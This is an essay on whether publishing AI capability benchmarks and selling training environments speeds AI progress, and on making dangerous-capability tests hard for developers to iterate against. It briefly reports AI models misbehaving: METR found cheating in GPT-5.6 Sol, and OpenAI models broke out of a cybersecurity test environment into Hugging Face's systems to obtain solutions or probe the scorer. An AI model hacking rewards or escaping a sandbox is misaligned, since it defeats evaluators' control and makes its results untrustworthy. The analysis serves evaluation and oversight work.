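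*Agent-RLVR* (2025), a paper on training coding agents with RL, credits SWE-bench with first defining the agents' task. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trained agents on 4,578 environments, none of them from projects in SWE-bench. By March 2026, *daVinci-Env* had 45,320 environments, about 20 times the number of tasks in SWE-bench. Training on them brought two models from the older Qwen2.5 series to 62.4% and 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

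These projects mainly took SWE-bench's method for making tasks. Jimenez and colleagues had pointed out that the method works on any Python project on GitHub and needs little human effort. Developers can therefore keep all 2,294 test tasks out of training and still produce as many similar ones as they like. Publishing a benchmark of office work such as GDPval helps them less, because each new task still requires an experienced professional or a generator that can imitate one.

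This public record mostly concerns groups behind the frontier. *daVinci-Env* reports 66.0%, while the best model in February 2026 scored 80.9%. Leading developers probably train on similar tasks, but they haven't said how much SWE-bench has helped them. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) still describes a shortage of working environments as the bottleneck in training such agents, so the template didn't solve that problem by itself.

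### Did the scores bring in money?

Nobody has publicly traced an investment to a SWE-bench score. Developers quote the scores when they release models, and investors presumably read them, but investors can also see how much programmers pay for coding tools.

The evidence is better for METR's time-horizon chart, because investors have cited it. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who has worked on several capability tests, quotes two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of long-horizon agents. They based this on METR's work. Two months earlier, an OpenAI employee had written, perhaps half-jokingly, that the world's stock markets depended on the chart.

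shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, also suspected that the chart had influenced significant investment, mostly on the basis of anecdotes. The post objects that such decisions rested on very few tasks. METR then had only six that take a person two to four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. Since the task descriptions are public, a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on such contests.

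Citing a chart doesn't prove that it changed a decision, since people also cite evidence for what they already planned to do. Still, it is hard to publish a result that alarms sceptics about AI without also encouraging investors, because both groups want to know whether the technology works.

### What would have happened without SWE-bench?

AI developers had good reasons to train models to repair software before SWE-bench came out. Programmers pay for coding tools, GitHub supplies the problems, and tests can check the answers. An earlier benchmark, HumanEval, graded short programs by running tests on them. If Jimenez and colleagues hadn't published SWE-bench, another group would probably have released something similar before long.

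SWE-bench can therefore take credit only for the extra progress made before a substitute would have appeared. If that would have taken nine months, and a public benchmark made coding ability improve 20% faster, SWE-bench brought progress forward by

$$9\ \text{months} \times 0.2 = 1.8\ \text{months}$$

Both inputs are invented because nobody has measured either. The effect could be close to zero for a large laboratory with good private tests and much larger for a university group without them.

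Skills with a public benchmark may improve faster than skills without one even if benchmarks have no effect, because researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills they expect to improve soon. It would help to know when the large laboratories began training on whole software projects, and whether they had planned to before a public benchmark for them existed. A benchmark probably has more effect on work that developers have neglected. For example, a public test of statutory filings might draw attention to a profession that no laboratory was working on.

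### The case for publishing

In 2023 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, argued in an essay for sharing information about what AI systems can do. The centre's evaluation team later became METR. Christiano wanted to share tasks, test results, and even details of how to build agents when those details were hard to separate from the results.

Christiano argued that this information helps people who manage risk more than people who build models. A company that underestimates its model may not protect it well enough against theft, or may rely on a safety test the model can recognise as a test. Governments also react largely to what AI can do. People who build models already know their strengths and weaknesses from daily use, and he thought many were pushing ahead so fast that extra enthusiasm would make little difference. As a "wild guess", he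 put the benefits at 5 to 10 times the harm from speeding up AI.

If the harm were twice what he assumed and the benefits half, a ratio of 5 would fall to 1.25, which still favours publishing. However, he named attracting investment and showing researchers what to improve as the two main ways information could speed up progress, and didn't count the use of published tests as templates for training. Few people were training agents that way in 2023, and SWE-bench came out only a few months later, but training on such templates is now the best documented of the three mechanisms.

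Some ways of publishing results give developers less to compete over. One reader worried that laboratories would compete for the best score on the centre's tests, and suggested reporting only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The evaluation team had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. This let outsiders see roughly how capable the agents were without giving developers a ranking to compete on.

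### A day now for half a day later

Christiano also argued that speeding up agents might be good for safety. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on training language models and far less on turning them into agents. If companies put off cheap improvements to agents until agents became profitable, they would then make those improvements in a rush, and AI might become much more capable just when it was most dangerous. Making the improvements early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

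Powerful AI would still arrive half a day sooner, so the trade favours safety only if time is worth more later. If *b* is the number of days that come back later, and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, then

$$\text{net gain} = b \times v - 1$$

| Days that come back | A later day must be worth more than |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.1 days now |
| 0.5 | 2 days now |
| 0.25 | 4 days now |
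| 0 | No value is high enough |

Christiano thought that a day with very powerful AI systems was worth about twice as much to safety researchers as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. They would have more realistic systems to study, and many more people would be working on the problem. At exactly twice the value, his trade only breaks even. It comes out ahead only if a later day is worth much more than that, or if the value of time for policy grows even faster, as he expected. A later day is also worth nothing extra unless governments and companies use it.

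Christiano was ambivalent about the net effect, and some of his assumptions look weaker now. He expected more time to come back in areas with little investment, but companies have since invested heavily in agents and environments, so less time should come back now than in 2023. He also considered agents a relatively safe way to build powerful AI, because people could read and check each step. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports AI safety work, replied that the fastest way to build agents would be to train them end to end on complicated environments, which makes them much harder to check. Developers have since done a lot of this kind of training. The cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol also fits badly with Christiano's impression that agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking became serious.

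None of this refutes Christiano's other argument for publishing, which is that better public understanding of AI is reason enough, whether or not faster progress on agents helps safety.

### What did AI safety specialists think?

Later in 2023 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wanted to fund benchmarks for agents and studies of AI's effects in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were larger. She was also worried about the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of many people can take a risky step, the person who takes it will tend to be the one who most overestimates its benefits. So she asked 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years. Thirty replied:

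| View of the funding plan | People |
| --- | --- |
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

The question's wording weakens the endorsement in the 25 positive answers. Cotra asked people to ignore opportunity cost, so they could answer "positive" and still think the money or her time would do more good elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most positive respondents, thought there was about an even chance that Cotra had something better to do. A "positive" answer also required only as much confidence as respondents ever have about disputed questions of AI strategy, which might not be much. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 in favour and 11 torn.

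Cotra chose the sample herself, though she tried to include the main schools of thought. She began her email by saying that she wanted to launch the programme, then explained why she thought it worthwhile. The survey wasn't anonymous, and one reader objected that someone with so much influence over funding in the field should have had an independent party run it. She is also married to Christiano, which she disclosed when explaining that his organisation's evaluation team couldn't apply for the money.

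Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, a majority (25 of 47, or 53%) would still have been in favour. But this calculation doesn't correct for how Cotra chose the 47, or for any reluctance to disagree with a funder.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered "no idea". He feared that tests would give a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities appeared. Habryka leaned positive but said it would be bad if the programme paid for a $5 million training run on a large variety of game environments. He was more comfortable with runs costing less than about $1 million. The survey is good evidence that Cotra wasn't defying her colleagues, but it provides little evidence about selling training environments to AI companies, which she didn't ask about.

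### Is METR's chart a Moore's law for AI?

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* argues that METR's chart helps cause the growth it describes. It compares the chart to Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In 2000 Moore called it "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so they invested enough to keep up.

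The essay suggests that AI companies treat the time-horizon trend in much the same way, even if they never train on METR's tasks. It concedes that governments seem to learn from the chart, but argues that companies and investors currently get more use out of it than the public does. It concludes, with some uncertainty, that the chart increases existential risk on balance. Its author now regrets some of this work, which included writing a task for METR, and prefers tests that push developers in a particular direction, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model.

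A commenter on the essay points out that METR published the chart in March 2025, too late to have influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet or any earlier model. Those models were already on the curve, and the faster growth since 2024 had already begun. This is a strong objection to the idea that the chart created the trend, though the chart could still have helped sustain it. The commenter also compares the trend to a law of physics that doesn't depend on anyone's will. That is less convincing, because companies choose how much to spend on larger training runs.

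The comparison with Moore's law has another weakness. Many companies contribute to each new generation of chips, including the suppliers of machines and materials, and a shared timetable helps them to be ready at the same time. An AI laboratory does more of the work itself and already wants to beat its rivals as soon as possible, so the chart would speed up a laboratory only if it would otherwise have aimed lower. The chart seems more likely to influence investors, who have less information of their own.

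The chart has also been somewhat useful to people managing risk. According to the reply, it informed the forecast *AI 2027*, and METR extrapolated time horizons in judging that further development after GPT-5.1 would pose little near-term risk. In other discussions of capability benchmarks, supporters argue that regulators need measurable thresholds and that successful predictions give people who warn about AI a track record. Critics answer that people in power ignore test results and will act only after a visible shock. If the critics are right, most of the benefit Christiano expected disappears, but the downside of faster progress remains.

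### Should safety-minded people build environments?

An AI company that buys a training environment will almost certainly train on it, whereas it may or may not train on a published benchmark. Some people in AI safety still recommend building environments. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, points out that companies test their models for general and dangerous capabilities but rarely for specific skills that would make the world safer. Its examples include finding flaws in other AI systems, defending computer networks and speeding up vaccine development. It wants people to write tests for these skills and turn them into training environments, since designing a good test is most of the work of building one.

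To find ideas for tasks, BlueDot suggests asking safety researchers to spend a couple of weeks writing down every time an AI tool fails them. Two people working full-time might then build a first batch of about 100 tasks in a month and sell it to an AI company. At the prices Barber and Denain report, 100 tasks would sell for $20,000 to $200,000.

BlueDot warns against general capabilities "dressed up in safety language". It counts better Python programming as a general capability and better use of TransformerLens, a tool for studying the inside of language models, as a safety skill. But TransformerLens is a Python library, and training a model to use it also trains the model to write code and run experiments, which are useful for any AI research. Training in one subject can also improve performance in others. The software training in *daVinci-Env* raised scores by up to 12 points in mathematics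 and 5 in science.

One critic in an online discussion of such projects expected most of these environments to become generic training data that makes models more capable. For example, the critic said a seller might present an environment for navigating Wikipedia as a way to reduce false statements, when it mainly trains a model to find information. The critic was more open to environments that train models to monitor other AI systems.

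Another participant thought that experienced safety researchers usually have more valuable work to do, but that building these environments is still worthwhile. Today's models often make false claims about whether they have finished a task, so a lie told for a dangerous reason is hard to distinguish from an ordinary one. If training made models more honest, a deliberate deception would stand out, and developers could set their monitoring systems to raise an alarm sooner. Honest models would be particularly useful for safety research, where results are often hard to check. This participant saw one main drawback, which is that AI companies would look more competent than they are and the public might miss some early warnings.

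What a task teaches depends on what its grader rewards. In the invoice environment, one task could reward the model for finding the missing invoice, which would teach bookkeeping. Another could remove the invoice from every folder and reward the model for reporting that it couldn't find it, which would teach honesty. A builder could test whether the safety tasks have a distinct effect by training one copy of a model on them and another on the same number of ordinary office tasks. If both copies improved equally at bookkeeping and at honest reporting, the safety tasks would have no advantage over the ordinary ones.

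Builders have a commercial reason to drift towards general capability, because their customers want models that sell. Barber and Denain found that suppliers already struggle to produce enough good tasks, so another skilled team would probably add to the total supply rather than take work from existing suppliers. This weakens the argument that safety-minded people can build ordinary office environments because someone else would have built them anyway. The shortage also means that honesty tasks may go unbuilt if the people who care about them stay away.

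## Are benchmarks of dangerous capabilities safer when developers cannot easily iterate against them?

A published test of office skills mostly helps companies make better products. Better performance at attacking computer networks or automating AI research may itself be dangerous, yet governments and outside evaluators need to know when a model acquires these skills. One possible compromise is a benchmark that is hard to iterate against. A developer iterates by changing a model, checking whether its score has risen, and changing it again. Iteration is easier when the developer can do this more cheaply, quickly and precisely.

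The argument for such benchmarks runs as follows:

1. Developers make the fastest progress on skills that they can measure cheaply and often.
2. Some skills are dangerous in themselves, such as automating AI research, attacking networks or making weapons.
3. A cheap, fast test of such a skill therefore helps developers produce the danger it measures.
4. Developers need to compare many small changes, while overseers need a verdict only when a new model appears.
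5. Making a test slow, costly or dependent on human graders therefore hampers developers more than it hampers overseers.

Three sources support parts of this argument, but none concludes that tests of dangerous skills should be slow or expensive. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the rapid growth of cyber skills partly to training that favours easily validated skills. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that sets of dangerous-capability tasks are dual use, because other people could train models on them. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says on an Epoch AI podcast that he wants a chess-puzzle test to stay moderately secret and low-profile so that laboratories don't focus on it. His concern is honest measurement rather than safety, since chess isn't dangerous.

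The first premise, that iterating against a benchmark improves skills as well as scores, has some support from outside agent benchmarks. If iteration raised only scores, a test that developers could easily iterate against would mislead overseers without adding to the danger. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* cites a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had optimised against for years. Models scored lower on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed, so most of the improvement was real, at least for recognising pictures.

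### What makes a benchmark easy to iterate against?

Ease of iteration has at least six parts:

| Part | Iteration is easy when | What overseers lose if it is harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | an attempt costs a dollar or two | money, for every model they test |
| Delay | results arrive overnight | warning time |
| Number of tasks | there are hundreds | coverage of the ways a model could do harm |
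| Noise | repeated runs give nearly the same score | confidence in a single verdict |
| Scoring | a program grades the work | agreement about what counts as success |
| Access | the developer has the tasks and the grader | outside checks for faulty tasks |

Access differs from the other five because an evaluator can withhold the tasks without making the measurement itself any worse.

A benchmark with few tasks can still be easy to iterate against. RE-Bench, the set of research problems by Wijk and colleagues, has only seven environments, but a program scores the results, so a developer could try each one thousands of times. Having few tasks can even make a score easier to raise, as shash42 argued in objecting to METR's time-horizon chart.

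A test can also be expensive to build but cheap to run, and cost discourages iteration only if the developer has to pay it again for every attempt. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), clients have asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. It would need unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so fifteen would cost $750,000 to $1.5 million. But once the tasks exist, a program can check whether an attack worked, so a developer that got hold of them could run them as often as it liked.

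A slow test limits how often a developer can test a model, revise it and test it again. If each test takes six weeks, the developer can complete about eight rounds a year. It can still test twenty versions of the model at once if it can afford to, so a slow but inexpensive test is only a partial obstacle.

### Two benchmarks and a five-point gain

Suppose two benchmarks measure the same dangerous skill, and a model passes half the tasks on each. A program grades 800 tasks on the automatic benchmark, at $1 per attempt. On the expert benchmark, specialists grade 15 tasks, at $1,500 per attempt. The standard error, which is roughly how far a measured pass rate tends to fall from the true one, is

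$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of tasks. When a developer compares two versions of a model, both scores contain this error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large.

| | Automatic benchmark | Expert benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of one run | $800 | $22,500 |
| Standard error of a score | 1.8 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard error of a difference | 2.5 points | 18.3 points |
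| Attempts per version to detect a 5-point gain | About 1,570 | About 1,570 |
| Cost of those attempts | About $1,570 | About $2.4 million |

The last two rows assume that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance threshold. Two runs of the automatic benchmark per version are enough. On the expert benchmark, each version would need to attempt every task about 105 times. Even then, the developer would learn only that the model had improved on those 15 tasks.

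Reinforcement learning would cost even more. At $1,500 per attempt, a single update the size of Xiaomi's, about 25,000 rollouts, would cost nearly $38 million.

The same noise makes the expert benchmark an unreliable warning of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a government requires extra security for any model that passes at least 8 of the 15 tasks. A model with a true pass rate of 40% would meet that threshold about 21% of the time, and a model with a true pass rate of 60% would fall below it just as often. With 800 tasks and a threshold of half, both errors would be very rare.

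Iterating against a noisy benchmark also inflates the reported score. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model and reports the best result, that score will be about 24 points too high on average on the expert benchmark and about 3 points too high on the automatic one. Overseers might then react as if the model had become more capable.

However, overseers need less precision than developers. With 65 expert-graded tasks, they could tell a model with a 40% pass rate from one with a 60% pass rate and be wrong only about 5% of the time. This would cost $97,500 per model, whereas a developer would need to spend about $2.4 million per version to detect a 5-point gain. This difference in what the two sides need is the strongest support for the argument. It also suggests that a test should be expensive per attempt but still have enough tasks to give a reliable result.

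The protection disappears for large improvements, because a developer seeking a 20-point gain needs only about 100 attempts per version, or roughly $150,000. A frontier laboratory can easily afford that if it cares about the skill. The calculation also treats tasks as independent, so overseers would need more than 65 tasks if many of them tested the same thing.

### Did human grading hold scores down?

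Scores on human-graded benchmarks of ordinary work have risen quickly even though these benchmarks are hard to iterate against. Testing one model on GDPval's public tasks takes experts about 2,000 hours, yet the best scores on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rose steeply within a year.

Developers probably achieved this through better base models, better harnesses and training on similar work, rather than by testing every small change on human graders. A dangerous skill could grow in the same way, as a by-product of general progress. Making its benchmark hard to iterate against can prevent only the growth that comes from optimising against the benchmark, and nobody has measured how much of the growth that is.

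Nor does slow grading stop a determined developer, since OpenAI still managed to improve an experimental GPT-5's GDPval performance with extra training.

### Open Philanthropy gave up convenience for validity

The best-known call for expensive benchmarks was meant to produce results that would change minds, not to make it harder for developers to iterate. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy asked researchers to propose tests of what AI agents could do in the real world, and it eventually made $25 million in grants. It wanted tests on which a high score would worry sceptics and a low score would reassure people who expected catastrophe soon.

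It therefore prioritized three properties, which it called the "three Cs". The first was construct validity, meaning that tasks should closely resemble real work. The second was that tasks should be consequential. The hardest ones should take an expert at least a few hours, and success on them should have obvious economic or security implications. The third was a continuous scale, on which scores rise gradually as models improve instead of jumping from near zero to near perfect.

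In exchange, Open Philanthropy was willing to accept tasks that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run, grading by human judgment, and results that vary between runs. It would also fund a benchmark with only ten or twenty tasks, which it contrasted with the 812 in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. A benchmark like this is close to the expert benchmark in the calculation above.

But Open Philanthropy didn't choose these features to slow developers down. It wrote that, other things being equal, a benchmark would be more valuable if it were cheap, reproducible and objectively scored, and had many tasks, but it expected these qualities to conflict with realism, which it preferred. If tests of dangerous skills are safer when developers can't easily iterate against them, being cheap would be a drawback in such a test, even if it didn't make the test less realistic.

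The preference for a continuous scale favors benchmarks that are easier to iterate against. Open Philanthropy suggested partial credit and simpler tasks that imitate steps of a harder one. Both give warning before a model can do the whole job, but they also give developers a training signal when every complete attempt fails, as partial credit does in GRPO.

Open Philanthropy addressed the risk of speeding up dangerous AI separately, through Cotra's survey. The slides for the call, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, mention withholding some benchmarks as one remedy but don't suggest making benchmarks slower.

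In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy moved further from favoring benchmarks that are hard to iterate against. It asked for harder tests of catastrophic risks, including tasks that take world-class experts days, but it also listed fine-grained scores and opportunities for feedback, for example from automatic graders, as bonuses. It reported that evaluators had already used several benchmarks from its earlier call to test models before release, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that a program can score. A funder that accepts slow tests may therefore still get fast ones, because they are easier to build and use.

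### A test in a biology laboratory

Tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons more closely resemble the expert benchmark. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts and organisations can do with and without a model. This requires human participants and, for biology, laboratories.

In 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind, in which 153 novices did practical work in a biology laboratory. The trial tested AI models from mid-2025 and, according to CSIS, found no significant effect on whether participants completed a multi-stage process.

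A developer would find it extremely hard to iterate against this trial. To test each new version of a model, it would have to recruit new people, because the previous participants would have learned from the work. It would also need laboratory space and safe substitutes for dangerous materials, and would have to wait weeks or months for the results.

The trial is also weak at detecting danger, for the same reasons. If it had two equal groups and 10% of the people without AI completed the work, AI would have had to raise completion to about 28% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial would probably have missed a smaller increase, which could matter a great deal if the work were dangerous, so "no significant effect" doesn't mean that the models gave no help.

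The result was also out of date when it appeared. METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If biology skills grew at that rate, which is far from certain, models tested in a six-month trial would have about a quarter of the newest models' ability by the time the results were published. Governments can learn from such a trial how well people turn written advice into laboratory work, but they can't use it to clear a model released a year later.

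A quicker test produced a more alarming result. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean a success rate of about 54% for the group with the model. Experts can judge a written plan much faster than anyone can carry it out, so a developer could iterate against such a test fairly easily. But carrying out a plan also takes materials and practical skill. If the gap between planning and doing is large, optimising for plans adds less danger than the scores suggest, and the slow trial gives overseers information that the quicker test can't.

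### Is secrecy a better protection?

An evaluator with 800 automatically graded tasks can measure a model precisely and repeat the test for every release while keeping the tasks from developers. This seems better than making the test noisy or slow, provided the tasks stay secret.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests keeping some evaluations as private held-out sets that don't overlap much with training tasks. Open Philanthropy also asks for private test sets in its 2025 call, mainly to detect contamination. If a model passes 80% of a benchmark's public tasks but only 60% of equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public tasks or very similar ones.

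Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret does not hide the skill they test. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to test general reasoning, keeps some tasks out of public view, yet Burnham says it became somewhat "bench-maxed", meaning that developers optimised for it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of about 0.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-3 at their release in March 2026, and 62.7% in September. General progress may explain much of that rise, but developers can still learn what to practise from the public examples, and the benchmark's fame gives them a reason to do so.

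FrontierMath shows why it matters who has access to a benchmark. The best models at first solved fewer than 2% of its unpublished problems. OpenAI then reported 25% for its o3 model. The 2025 call notes that OpenAI ran the test itself, used much more compute than earlier tests, and had access to the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems said they would have had second thoughts if they had known about OpenAI's involvement. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders couldn't rule it out. A benchmark hidden from the public but open to one developer is least protected from that developer, which is where protection matters most. By September 2026, Epoch AI considered even the hardest tier saturated, according to QbitAI.

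METR's tasks are only partly private. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how METR labels the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of its time-horizon tasks. Some tasks have been seen and used only by METR. Others have a public problem but no public solution, and some have both. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, though it is unclear how many of these are among the 97 METR used for its chart. Even the private label is a best guess, since someone else may have published a similar task by coincidence.

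When a game designer offered METR material for a task, METR's founder, Barnes, asked how much it would cost for the designer to write up the task and not publish it anywhere it might get into training data. The designer could still email the game to people who wanted to play it.

The protection then depends partly on the evaluator's security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Holding out a test set also doesn't protect it from a model that can break in and take it. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CSIS says they did so to get solutions to the test, but METR investigated and concluded that they seemed more interested in how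 the scorer worked.

Two ways of iterating against a private benchmark are harder to prevent. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually sends the tasks to the developer's servers, so the developer may keep a copy unless a contract forbids it. A developer can also iterate against tasks it never sees by submitting unlimited versions and getting an exact score for each. The evaluator can limit submissions or report only whether a model has crossed a threshold, an option that *Model evaluation for extreme risks* includes. That result can help a government decide whether to act, but it gives a developer very little information about which of two similar versions is better.

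Secrecy also hides mistakes in the tasks. Outside engineers could inspect SWE-bench's faulty tests because the tasks were public. An evaluator could reduce this problem by releasing private tasks after a year or two. By then the newest models may pass nearly all of them, so developers would gain little from practising on them. Other researchers could then check whether earlier warnings rested on sound tasks.

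### Can developers build a cheap substitute?

A laboratory that can't afford to run the expert benchmark repeatedly could write 800 similar tasks, grade them with a program or a model, and use the expert benchmark only for a final check. Burnham assumes that large laboratories already have well-funded internal test suites. He adds that a developer may happen to buy a training environment that closely resembles an outsider's hidden benchmark.

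Evaluators have good reasons to build such substitutes themselves. In the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), METR's founder explains that METR starts with a story of how AI could cause a catastrophe and lists what the model would have to do. The most realistic test might take weeks and use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing, so METR looks for shorter, cheaper tasks, and more of them to reduce noise. Ideally, it would end up testing only the few hard steps that still hold models back, perhaps with a set of questions about what to do next.

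Each step makes the test easier to run and repeat, but also easier to optimise against. If METR succeeded completely, it would have a quick measure of the skill a model still needs to become dangerous. That measure would be ideal for warning overseers, but also for helping a developer train a model in that skill. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also distinguishes between general comparisons of capability, tests of the particular skills whose absence limits a threat, and simulations of the threat itself. The tests of limiting skills seem the most sensitive to publish, because they show where practice would help most.

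Cheaper substitutes for agent tests are still imperfect. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a filter that keeps only tasks with historical pass rates of 30 to 70%. The filter cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 without changing model rankings much, but similar methods make simple question-and-answer tests 100 to 200 times cheaper. At best, the filter would reduce the cost of a $22,500 run to about $6,400, and using fewer tasks would not make small gains easier for a developer to detect.

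Replacing the human graders with an AI judge saves more. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge graded freelance projects far too leniently but ranked models in almost the right order. A developer can therefore often use such a judge to find out which version of a model is better, although an overseer can't rely on it to determine whether the work is acceptable.

The objection about substitutes is therefore strong for skills that consist mostly of text and code. It is weaker for skills such as practical laboratory work, where nobody knows how to imitate the expensive test. Even there, a developer could occasionally run the expensive test to learn which cheaper tests predict its result. In 2025, Open Philanthropy called for research on the same question so that evaluators would know when to pay for an expensive test.

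### Overseers have to repeat the test too

A developer may release several models a year, and each may need a new test. METR published its summary of an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day Anthropic launched the model. CSIS wants agencies to require recurring evaluations and to reassess a model after any material change in its performance.

Time and expert graders are scarcer than money. Running the 65-task expert benchmark on twenty models would cost just under $2 million, and METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though it has many other uses for the money. If the test takes six weeks and a developer wants to release a model in two, the developer must either delay the release or get any warning after the model is out.

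Evaluators could use a cheap private test to choose which models get the expensive one. If it flagged five of the twenty, the cost of experts would fall to about $490,000. The cheap test could miss a dangerous model, so evaluators should set its threshold low and sometimes run the full test on models it didn't flag. Burnham suggests another routine, in which people ask AI to do things it obviously can't yet do and try again every four months or so. He accepts that human-graded scores would arrive more slowly than automatic ones.

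Evaluators also need to iterate to measure a model properly. Barnes describes first giving a model a set of development tasks and removing failures that have nothing to do with its ability, such as a tool that doesn't work, before running the real test. Without this preparation, a dangerous model could fail because of its harness. People fail for accidental reasons too. For example, an Anthropic engineer got no score on one of METR's tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious idea that didn't work. If every attempt costs $1,500 and takes weeks, an evaluator may not be able to tell an accident from a lack of skill, and will tend to underestimate the model. When the capability being tested is dangerous, underestimating it is a worse mistake than overestimating it.

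Evaluators could practise on similar but cheaper tasks and save the expensive ones for the final measurement. But once those practice tasks exist, a developer could iterate against them too.

### Do developers want the dangerous skill?

A cheap benchmark is most useful to a developer that wants to raise the score. Commercial incentives differ a lot between dangerous capabilities, so the same design won't suit all of them:

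| Capability | Developer's incentive to improve it | Quality of cheap substitutes | Most useful protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | Strong | Good for coding and optimisation, poor for judgment | Outside measures of how research is changing |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Mixed, but substantial | Good | Secret tasks and limited access to results |
| Making biological weapons | Weak, though general biology skills are valuable | Good for written plans, poor for laboratory work | Restricting dangerous task data, plus occasional slow trials |

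Open Philanthropy's 2025 call says that developers have strong economic incentives to improve AI research skill because it would speed up their own work, and that machine learning has fast feedback and needs little physical work. A developer can measure the skill on its own research every day. It therefore loses very little when an outside benchmark costs $22,500 per run, but universities and safety groups lose a test they could have afforded if it were cheaper.

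For the automation of AI research, it may be better to measure how AI is changing research than how well a model does on a test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect real automation or show whether oversight is keeping up. They propose other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital and how researchers use their time. If a laboratory's spending shifted from salaries to computing while its researchers spent less time writing code, that would be a sign of automation even if no benchmark score had changed. A developer can't use the spending share as a reward in training, but outsiders need the company's help to see it. METR has independently assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026.

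Biological weapons are almost the opposite case. In the online discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, one participant points out that AI companies' profit motive fits the public interest here. Companies use such tests to make their products safer, and no ordinary customer pays for a better weapon. The same participant is much less sure about benchmarks of research and software skills. A company that doesn't want its model to help build weapons won't iterate to improve that skill, so slowing down the test does little to prevent misuse by the company. The worry is that someone else will train an open model on the task data. A contributor to WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, says in the same discussion that they would really not want anyone to use it that way. Restricting access to the dangerous material addresses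 that risk directly and still lets evaluators run the test quickly and often.

Cyberattack falls between the two. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether one then repairs it or exploits it, and companies sell the repair. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train a skill that criminals can use, although one participant in another online debate wasn't worried about AI researchers optimising for cybercrime. Xiaomi included cybersecurity in its reinforcement learning, and Cisco told Axios that it had built an internal benchmark for its security models because existing tests could no longer measure them. Slowing down tests of dangerous capabilities wouldn't stop such companies from iterating against their own faster ones. Overseers would do better to keep a fresh supply of secret vulnerabilities and have each one repaired after the test, so that neither the model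 nor its developer could use it again.
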